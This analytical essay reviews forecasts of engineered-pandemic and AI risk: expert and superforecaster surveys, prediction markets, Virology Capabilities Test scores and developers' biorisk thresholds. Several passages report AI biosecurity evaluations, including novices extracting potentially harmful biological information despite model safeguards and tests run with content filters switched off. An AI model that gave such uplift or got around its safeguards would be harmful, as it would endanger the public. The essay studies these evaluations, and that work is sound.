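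The market about an end-to-end weapons plan by the end of 2026 has a different problem, because its price partly reflects how traders expect its creator to decide what counts. One trader on Manifold doubted that AI companies would announce that a model had this capability, and expected at most a vague statement about concerning abilities. The creator replied that a vague statement wouldn't be enough, but that an announcement of expert-level knowledge, based on rigorous experiments, probably would. The creator compared this to the risk levels that Anthropic and OpenAI assign to their models. Both companies strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models might give dangerous help, which is a weaker claim than having demonstrated it. Traders could reasonably disagree about whether that counts.

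The RAND Forecasting Initiative has also tried questions that will resolve soon. It asked how many people will earn US research doctorates in microbiology and immunology between 2026 and 2030, and how much seed funding biotechnology start-ups will raise, to help estimate how many people outside governments could cause a pandemic. In Righetti's model, the number of qualified people was already one of the best-supported inputs, and the most uncertain was how many of them would want to cause a pandemic. More accurate forecasts of doctorates would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place. Karger and colleagues call good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive", and these questions seem to illustrate the difficulty.

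The RAND Forecasting Initiative also has questions about scientific milestones toward "mirror life", hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. These questions may be more useful, since reaching an early milestone would give warning before the danger exists.

### Good Judgment and the origin of COVID-19

Righetti's citation of Good Judgment leads to *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), a study in which 54 superforecasters estimated how the pandemic had begun. Good Judgment did not ask them about future bioterrorism. Their combined estimate was a 74% probability of natural spread from animals, 25% of a research-related accident and 1% of anything else, including deliberate release.

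The group worked from December 2023 to February 2024 and wrote more than 750 comments. The survey's client sent them questions and a reading list covering both sides, after which their forecast for a natural origin fell from 73% to 67%. It recovered as they looked more closely at genetic studies and the history of natural spillovers. Ten of the 54 still thought an accident was the most likely cause. Good Judgment reports that the group mostly agreed on the base rates but disagreed about whether Chinese officials had behaved as any authoritarian government would in a crisis or as if they were hiding an accident.

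The survey does have a use in forecasting, because a probability allows forecasters to count COVID-19 in part when they estimate the base rate of human-caused epidemics. A quarter of an event in the eight decades since the Second World War is

0.25 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3% a year, which happens to be the median baseline in FRI's 2025 study. Adding the 1977 flu as a certain case would raise the rate to about 1.6%. The 25% can't be scored unless decisive evidence about the origin emerges, so it has the same weakness as a forecast for 2100.

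Good Judgment's free public forecasts on disease in 2024 were about natural influenza. Its *Public Interest Superforecasts* (2024) gave a 1% chance that the WHO would declare H5N1 an international emergency before 2025, and the WHO did not.

### A laboratory death in Siberia

Forecasters can also respond to a single event much faster than anyone could organise a survey. In early October 2026 a worker at an anti-plague institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk died, reportedly of plague. Russian authorities denied that a laboratory accident had occurred and described the illness as pneumonia of unknown cause. The blog Astral Codex Ten collected several forecasts of what might follow.

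Sentinel, a group of forecasters with winning records in tournaments, publishes probabilities for emerging global risks. It gave a 0.7% chance, with a range of 0.1% to 2.0%, that plague would kill more than 1,000 people worldwide in the next 12 months. Its forecasters noted that no further cases were known, contacts had been isolated quickly and antibiotics usually stop plague. They allowed for the possibility that the strain was resistant to antibiotics or that the disease was not plague. Some were more interested in whether the institute had been working on biological weapons, which the 0.7% estimate does not cover.

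The blog also includes forecasts of 1% and 0.2% from two AI systems. The 1% forecast started from WHO figures of 423 plague deaths between 2019 and 2025, about 60 a year, with a maximum of 79 in 2023. The threshold of 1,000 deaths is about 13 times that maximum. When questioned further, the system attributed nearly all of its 1% to the regular epidemics in Madagascar and put the chance of a global pandemic starting from the Russian laboratory at "effectively zero". Starting in 2019 leaves out a 2017 outbreak in Madagascar that killed about 200 people, more than in any of the years counted but still only a fifth of the threshold.

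Because the question counts plague deaths from any source, 0.7% is close to an upper limit on the probability Sentinel gives to a large plague outbreak from this laboratory. The figure is useful to someone deciding whether to worry that week. As with other rare events, a year without a large outbreak would provide little evidence about whether Sentinel's forecast or the AI forecasts were more accurate. The three answers are also less independent than they look, because everyone was reading the same few reports.

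Polymarket traders gave a 5% chance that the WHO would declare plague a pandemic, which would seem to require an outbreak far worse than one that killed 1,000 people. The blog dismissed the price on the grounds that markets handle very small probabilities badly. The cost of tying up money supports this view, because it discourages traders from betting against unlikely events.

He trusts the AI forecasts because of a recent Metaculus Cup, a contest on short-run questions, in which he reports that AI systems beat the top human forecasters for the first time. Two years earlier, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that leading models did about as well as the median member of the public and significantly worse than superforecasters. The improvement is large, but it was measured on questions that resolve often enough to score. It is unknown whether these systems, or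 people, can tell a 0.2% risk from a 1% risk.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel that answers new questions in each wave. For wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about major risks from AI.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming that such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and 50% by 2035. For the experts, that implies roughly a 16% overall chance by 2031.

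The threshold is very low compared with those in the biological surveys, and a single airliner crash could meet it. The 2026 Delphi study also used $100 billion as one of its markers of catastrophe. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems that are autonomous or use AI. Deliberate human weaponisation of AI was in the next tier, along with transport accidents.

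That ranking can't show how worried the panel was about biology. "Weaponisation" could mean a pathogen, a drone or something else, and FRI's summary doesn't separate them. The panel also ranked the causes of an event that may kill only 50 people. A danger that is unlikely to cause the first such event can still account for much of the risk of the worst ones.

FRI also asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It described a slow scenario, in which AI by 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert forecasts were:

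| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The fivefold difference holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. With rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%. FRI also calculated the share of the total risk that each person attributed to AI, and the median expert's share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

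An engineered pandemic could fall on either side of that division. Some experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. They would presumably count a pandemic toward AI risk if a chatbot had helped the attacker. Others thought the older dangers were substantial even without AI. Two people with the same view of biological risk could therefore give quite different figures for AI, and the published medians would not show this.

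The other recent waves that FRI lists covered robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics, AI research and development, and AI timelines. None was devoted to biology, though the security wave may have included a biological question. FRI planned to focus the next wave on the benefits of AI.

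## When AI milestones in biology were expected and when they were reached

Researchers can check a forecast of when AI will reach a given skill in biology much sooner than a forecast of an epidemic, and the outcomes of a few such forecasts are already known. The largest set comes from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose participants estimated the risk of an epidemic and said when they expected AI to reach each of the thirteen capabilities. FRI reports that most experts expected these between 2030 and 2040.

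The participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025. When FRI published the study in July 2025, it counted one capability as reached and another as probably reached. The table shows where the four scenarios described earlier stood in October 2026.

| Capability | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | Reached in April 2025 | Comparison by SecureBio and FRI |
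| AI performs strongly on long-form written questions about biological threats | Probably reached by July 2025 | FRI's judgement |
| AI enables 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | Apparently not reached by mid-2025 models, no public test since | Active Site's trial, with an easier virus |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | Not reached by mid-2025 models, no public test since | Active Site's trial, with an easier virus |

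A company can run a written test on the day it finishes training a model, but testing the influenza scenarios takes a laboratory, a comparison group and several months. Most of the known outcomes are therefore for the capabilities that are easiest to test, which may also be the ones AI reaches first. The top two rows don't show that the other forecasts were just as wrong.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

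SecureBio wanted the VCT to measure the practical knowledge that virologists pick up at the bench and from colleagues. It recruited virologists to write questions from their own laboratory experience. They had at least one year of graduate research, and just under six years on average, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

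Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing the other's identity. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web access and dropped the ones they could answer. The 68 contributors submitted more than 500 questions, of which 322 remained, 221 with an image and 101 with only text. The test leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

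SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas they had named as their specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

A score of 22% sounds terrible for specialists, but the marking explains much of it. In the format used for these comparisons, a question lists between four and ten statements, and the answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Take a question with five statements, and a virologist who judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

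0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22.

o3's score would correspond to about 85% accuracy per statement. o3 was clearly better than the virologists, but "twice the score" probably overstates the difference in knowledge. Random guessing would score about 3%.

AI had passed the typical virologist well before o3. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, beat 89% of the experts. FRI's survey was just starting then, and SecureBio did not publish the comparison until April 2025. Most participants therefore probably forecast when AI would beat a team of virologists without knowing that it already beat about nine in ten individual virologists.

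They could also have extrapolated a trend. According to *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, the best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold between models released in November 2022 and those released in April 2025, doubling about every 14 months. Scores can't keep doubling for long on a test with a maximum of 100%, but the trend would have made a date after 2030 hard to defend.

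### Whether o3 met the forecast's criterion

FRI's question was about the best of five teams, so beating individual virologists would not have satisfied it. A team should set a higher bar because its members can pool their knowledge. Open Philanthropy made a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how a group of experts performs on the VCT (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025), and the comparison with o3 followed.

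FRI's descriptions of the result differ slightly. In the text of their memo, Williams and colleagues write that o3 "can already match" a group of top-performing virologists, but the caption to their chart is about when AI will *outperform* the best of the five teams. According to the paper's abstract, language models crossed the threshold. If o3 only tied with the best team, the event on the chart had arguably not yet happened in April 2025.

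Later models make this objection less important. If o3 was about level with the best team, a model that scored several points higher on the same test would have beaten it:

| Model | Released | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
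| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | April 2026 | 52% |

The first five scores come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks AI results on this test. The last comes from SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier.

The conditional forecasts also assumed that the result would come from an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 was available by then. So the condition is met under either wording, unless the teams answered a set of questions on which the models do unusually badly. The human side of the check is the weakest part, because there were only five teams, the best team's performance depends on who agreed to take part, and SecureBio and FRI ran the comparison themselves.

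The median forecast date was more than five years too late, and o3 came out about two months after the survey closed. But a median still allows for earlier dates. As calculated earlier, the experts' risk figures are consistent with each other only if they gave this result at most a 20% chance by early 2026. If they gave it 15%, the result was about as surprising as rolling a six on one die. The probable success on long-form questions is weaker evidence against the forecasts than a second independent miss would be, because the same models produced both results.

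The best score has risen more slowly since April 2025. It rose 9 points in the four months from o1 to o3, and 8 points in the following year. The test itself may be part of the reason. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and as scores rise, more of a model's "errors" could be mistakes in the key. Some models also refuse questions they classify as dangerous. On a related SecureBio test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions.

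Scores from different reports aren't always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only questions without images and reports an expert score of 21.1% on them. It also lists the full test as having 279 questions, not 322, so it may have used a different version.

### What a written test shows about laboratory ability

The VCT's designers had good reason to think it would be relevant to real laboratory work, because they asked virologists where people get stuck without an experienced colleague and based the questions on the answers. AI also does well on similar tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6% on BioLP-Bench, which asks for the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Human experts scored 38.4%.

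Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reports that SecureBio tested AI-written protocols in real laboratories, and the talk's summary concludes that the models' abilities carry over to practice. Laboratory tests are better evidence than a test score, because a protocol that works must be largely correct. But they do not show whether a beginner could follow the protocol, notice when it was going wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help.

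Each VCT answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and individual virologists were worse at finding that consensus than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio thinks the models are good at it because they have pieced together the equivalent of conversations with hundreds of specialists from papers, forums and patents. That makes them something like a well-informed panel of colleagues. But VCT questions come from experts who already know which details matter and have taken a clear picture of the right thing. SecureBio accepts that asking a good question takes some expertise, but says that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can teach a beginner enough to ask one.

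Sceptics want a direct test of that reply. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that anyone who claims AI raises biological risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. It found the research at the time immature and often speculative. The Active Site trial comes closest to such a test. In it, novices who could use o3 and other models completed the core tasks no more often than novices with the internet alone. SecureBio's own *2025 in Review* calls the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question.

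The two results are compatible. The VCT shows that expert-level advice is available to anyone who can ask for it properly, and the trial shows that beginners in 2025 mostly couldn't turn that advice into finished laboratory work. SecureBio also asked some of its virologists about language models. None said they were using them in their work, but almost all expected a model that did well on such questions to make them much more productive.

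### Novices at a computer

Some biology work goes beyond a written test but can still be done at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the early-2026 study mentioned earlier, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT. Some novices had only the internet, and others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

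The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio or some other estimate from a statistical model. The same study describes a roughly fourfold improvement on the test of dangerous human pathogens as the most extreme case, and an overall ratio can't be larger than the largest ratio that goes into it. If 4.16 is an odds ratio, a novice who would have got 20% of the questions right alone would get about 51% right with AI, or two and a half times as many.

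The study was also small, although it covered eight problem sets. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, switching between the two conditions from one task to the next. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, whereas the novices had ample time, so comparing the two groups partly compares their working conditions.

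The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On such questions, a novice with AI is largely passing on the model's answer and sometimes making it worse. The study is therefore better evidence about whether untrained people can get information from the models than about what those people can do. The evidence on access is strong, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

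This helps explain the contrast with Active Site. AI can do nearly all of a task that calls for a correct answer, but a person still has to do most of the work of keeping cells alive for several weeks. FRI's experts expected both kinds of milestone in the 2030s. Their forecast was much too late for the first kind, and nobody knows yet whether it was right for the second.

### Thresholds that developers have declared

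AI companies have also announced that their models reached, or might have reached, certain levels of biological risk, and people sometimes cite these announcements as if they were test results. OpenAI's safety framework calls a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and "Critical" if it could help experts develop highly dangerous new ones. In spring 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to reach the High level soon.

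In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's forecast therefore came true within months, but the company had made the forecast, written the criterion and decided when to act as if a model had met it.

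Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under "ASL-3", a stricter set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give such help.

One of the measurements behind that decision came from a small trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who didn't. Anthropic had taken a fivefold increase as the sign of significant risk. But the group without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold increase would have required a score of 125%, which was impossible if scores were capped at 100%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* notes that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

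A declaration of this kind mostly means that a company could no longer point to a model's poor scores on written tests to argue that it was safe. Models had beaten experts on those tests, and the companies had no laboratory evidence to use instead. The declarations therefore don't count as evidence separate from the test scores.

The next classifications went further. Teran reports that OpenAI and Anthropic put GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, at equivalent levels. Each company thought its model could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not match expert help in developing new catastrophic weapons. Anthropic called the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". The developers made these judgements themselves, based partly on measurements by outside testers.

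Interpreting SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 takes a lot of judgement. The model did better than essentially all the experts on four written tests. On a set of computer-based tasks, it beat the median expert but not the best rival models. On another set, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. SecureBio's specialists also spent about 22 hours in conversation with two pre-release versions. They thought these versions would probably be of limited help to novices because they tended to withhold practical detail, and were more concerned about experienced people using them to plan research. OpenAI defines its High level by help to novices, so the scores and the specialists' main concern relate to somewhat different people.

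Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

### Predictions by specialists and company heads

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has collected shorter-range predictions. The first of its reviews, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), drew on interviews and discussions with 21 experts in late 2025. It listed several developments expected within 6 to 18 months, including AI systems that could automatically run cycles of making, testing and refining a biological design, and laboratories that came closer to working without people.

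An update in the spring of 2026 reported that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had shown GPT-5 designing and carrying out 36,000 experiments in such a cycle. This seems to fulfill the first prediction within half a year, but the experts Teran consulted said that automated laboratories could still handle only particular procedures, not the variety of work a human researcher does. Both descriptions are accurate, and the prediction had no criteria for deciding whether it had been met. It also had no probability attached, so nobody can score it.

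The same update reports that some experts had seen a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic might be holding back out of caution. A capability can arrive late because companies decide not to build or release it, so FRI's participants had to guess at those decisions too. An expert who expected more caution from companies would have given later dates for reasons unrelated to biology.

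For the next two to five years, the first review predicted that language models would run biological workflows at least as well as human experts. The update predicted systems in which AI designs a molecule, a laboratory tests it, and the model learns from the result without human involvement. Such systems might remove the need for the hands-on skill that has limited novices so far. Counted from the interviews, that period runs from roughly late 2027 to early 2031, earlier than most of FRI's experts expected their own list of capabilities.

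The experts disagreed about how fast the field was moving. Some thought AI models trained on genetic sequences were revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. Some thought a capable enough system could make large advances with existing biological data, while others thought the data was too messy and incomplete.

In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee that, on a simple extrapolation, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks. By the end of that period in July 2026, Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out such help for novices, and several models had outscored virologists on written tests, but the only sizeable laboratory trial of novices had found no clear benefit. Amodei's dates predicted what models would know far better than those of FRI's experts did. It is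 unresolved whether he was right about what models would let people do, and "a substantial risk" would be compatible with either answer.

### Whether the experts' own figures now imply 1.5%

The median expert in FRI's 2025 study put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched the best team on the VCT. AI has since matched that team, but the results of a later survey fit poorly with the inference that experts now put the risk at 1.5% a year. That inference would be valid for any single expert who held both views and had learned nothing else important.

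Parry and colleagues recruited the later panel to forecast the Active Site trial. Active Site first approached FRI in August 2025, four months after the VCT result became public and a month after FRI reported that the condition had been met. The 77 forecasters still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028 before learning the trial's result, and 0.2% afterward.

The later panel's lower median doesn't come from a few unusual answers. About half of the earlier experts put the risk at 1.5% or more under the assumption. At most 19 of the 77 members of the later panel can have given an answer that high, because three-quarters of them put the risk at 1% or lower. If each member had been equally likely to answer above or below 1.5%, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

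The later question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. This should have raised the forecasts, which makes the gap harder to explain.

The two groups also had different members. The earlier median came from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, while the later panel included 30 superforecasters, nearly two-fifths of the total. A group with more sceptics might have started from a lower figure. Its typical member might have said 0.06% in 2024 and since raised that fivefold. FRI didn't survey this panel before the VCT result, so nobody can rule this out. But the superforecasters in the earlier study gave answers similar to the experts', so the mix of people is unlikely to explain everything.

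Some of the later forecasters may also not have heard about the VCT or had it in mind. Parry and colleagues don't mention reminding them. A working virologist, particularly one who doesn't use language models, can miss a result that has been public for months.

The most likely explanation seems to be that people respond differently to imagined results than to real ones. Participants who imagined AI matching the best virologists may have pictured something more impressive than a chatbot they could try for themselves. The survey's format probably encouraged this, because someone who has just written 0.3% and is then asked to suppose a worrying development will feel that a higher number is expected. The later panel showed the same habit when it gave a higher risk assuming that a repeat of the trial would find 5% success than it gave with no assumption.

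Safeguards may also have influenced the forecasts. By late 2025 the leading companies had added protections against biological misuse to their models. FRI's experts had expected such protections, combined with other measures, to bring the risk back close to the baseline. A forecaster could have accepted that the VCT result was alarming and still answered 0.3% because the companies had responded, but this would have required a generous view of their response, since the other measures were not in place.

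Someone who quotes 1.5% as the current expert estimate is therefore quoting a forecast that experts made about a hypothetical scenario. The later 0.3% may also be unreliable, because those forecasters may not have taken a surprising result seriously. FRI could check by telling the original 46 experts that AI has met the condition and asking them for the 2028 risk again. Anyone who had said 1.5% and now said 0.3% would need to explain what had changed.

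## Where biosecurity experts and generalist forecasters disagree, and who has been more accurate

In FRI's 2025 study, superforecasters and experts gave similar estimates of the risk of an epidemic in 2028, and both groups expected AI to take years longer to match virologists than it did. In the earlier XPT, however, their forecasts of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of 100.

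The table lists the two groups' median forecasts from the separate studies. Most of the 2022 figures come from Williams, and the XPT's forecasts for 2030 and 2050 come from Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Figures without a percentage sign are expected numbers of events.

| Study | Event | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Extinction from an engineered pathogen | By 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
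| XPT, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | By 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| XPT, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | By 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| XPT, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | By 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| XPT, 2022 | Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | By 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| XPT, 2022 | Laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people | By 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
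| XPT, 2022 | Non-state attacks that kill at least 1,000 | By 2050 | 1 | 2 |
| XPT, 2022 | Non-state attacks that kill at least 100,000 | By 2050 | 0.038 | 0 |
| XPT, 2022 | State attacks that kill at least 100,000 | By 2050 | 0.15 | 0 |
| FRI survey, 2024–25 | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | In 2028 | Similar to experts | 0.3% |
| Review of Righetti's model, 2025 | Lone attacker's epidemic kills over 10,000 | In one year, without new AI help | 0.1% (all 11 reviewers) | 0.2% (six experts) |
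| Active Site forecasts, 2025 | Novices with AI complete the core tasks (result: 5.2%) | 2025 trial | 16% | 40% (virologists) |

Expert and generalist forecasts differ by a factor of 100 for extinction, by a factor of nearly four for the death of a tenth of humanity, and hardly at all for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts were more optimistic than the generalists about laboratory escapes, the largest attacks and natural catastrophes.

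The gap also depends on the date. The experts' median forecast for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity is about five times the superforecasters' for the period to 2030 or 2050, but two and a half times for the period to 2100. Clancy converted these forecasts into annual risks, excluding futures that AI or another catastrophe had already transformed. The superforecasters' estimate stays between 0.04% and 0.06% a year, while the experts' is 0.18% until 2030, 0.41% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.13% from 2050 to 2100. The experts seem to have expected a few dangerous decades followed by better defences.

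The experts' median forecast was zero attacks with 100,000 deaths by 2050. They may have rounded a low number down to zero, but they put the chance of a far larger disaster by then at 8%, which weakens that explanation. Rounding down would be natural if they had put that chance at about 4%, as spreading their 10.25% evenly over time would imply.

The expert panels also disagree with each other. The XPT's experts gave an engineered pathogen a 0.18% annual chance of killing about 80 million people. The experts in the 2025 study gave 0.3% to any human-caused epidemic that killed at least 100,000. Both estimates could be right only if more than half of such epidemics went on to kill 80 million. The later panel, which included many laboratory biologists, was probably less worried than the XPT's 14 biorisk experts.

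Comparing medians understates how much the two groups' views overlapped. Clancy estimates that about 15 to 20 percent of experts were no more worried than the typical superforecaster. Roughly one superforecaster in ten was at least as worried as the typical expert.

The difference is still large enough to matter to a government. In Clancy's model, the danger rises in the late 2030s. From then on, the superforecasters' forecasts imply additional deaths equal, on average, to another COVID-19 every 48 years, and the experts' imply one every two and a half years. The experts' average is high because it includes rare disasters many times larger than COVID-19, not because they expected pandemics that often.

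### Why the medians can't simply be added

In 2022 the superforecasters expected 0.038 non-state attacks and 0.15 state attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050. Adding the two and dividing by the 28 years gives

(0.038 + 0.15) ÷ 28 ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7% a year.

That is more than twice the 0.3% that experts gave in 2025 for an event that also included accidents. On this comparison, the 2022 generalists were more pessimistic than the experts.

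The sum isn't quite legitimate, because the median of a total can differ from the total of the medians. Suppose three people forecast attacks of this size:

| | State attacks | Non-state attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both medians are zero, yet the median person expects 0.2 attacks in total. This could partly explain the experts' two zeros. Adding medians can also overstate the total. If the three people had answered (0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), the medians would add up to 0.4, but the median total would still be 0.2.

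The comparison with 0.3% still holds despite this problem. At least half of the superforecasters who answered the question about state attacks expected 0.15 or more, and including non-state attacks can only raise that number. If the same people answered both questions, their median total is at least 0.15 attacks, or about 0.5% a year.

But two other differences between the questions could account for the gap. Attacks with an agent that doesn't spread between people count in the XPT, but might not count as an epidemic in the later survey. The 0.7% is also an average over 28 years, and a forecaster who expected the risk to grow would give a lower figure for 2028. In the extreme case, where the risk rose steadily from zero in 2022, the same total would imply just under 0.3% for 2028.

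### The 38 resolved questions

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. It found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a statistically insignificant gap. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

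Neither group's individual forecasts beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

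Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
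| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to one, the ratio between the products of the two columns. They aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would do badly on all four, so the true figure is much lower.

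The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This improved their accuracy on AI, which progressed quickly, but reduced it on climate technology, which didn't. The scores therefore give no general reason to prefer either group on engineered pathogens, because it isn't clear whether biological risk will resemble AI or climate technology. However, AI progress is directly relevant to biological risk, and experts have the better record on AI.

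### How little of this was about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary lists only one biological subject among the 38 questions, bioweapons. It does not give the number of bioweapons questions or their outcomes. No bioweapon attack is publicly known to have killed 1,000 people from 2022 to 2025, so any question about attacks on that scale must have resolved "no". Williams had expected questions on malaria deaths and mRNA vaccines to resolve in 2024, but the summary mentions neither.

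The absence of attacks is only weak evidence that superforecasters have been more accurate than experts. The superforecasters' median forecast implies about a 3.6% chance per year of a non-state attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and the experts' implies about 7.1%. Two years without such an attack therefore favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07 to one.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. It includes the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both groups put at about two. The result will show how accurate those forecasts were, but because they are so similar, it will show little about which group was more accurate.

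The resolved questions also don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute split participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and found no significant relationship between accuracy and forecasts of any of the long-run risks.

The XPT report found that participants who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower forecasts of risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth of predictors put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as evidence for the lower forecasts. The best predictors in the two groups also differed by less than a factor of three, compared with six for the groups as a whole. But people with ordinary views may simply find others easier to predict.

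### Evidence from other forecasts

Clancy also found one older set of biological forecasts that he could check. In 2014 Gary Ackerman, later one of Righetti's reviewers, published a report in which biosecurity experts and futurists estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Clancy added up the estimates:

- The experts' lower bounds imply 1.23 attacks.
- Their midpoints imply 2.75.
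- Their upper bounds imply 5.4.

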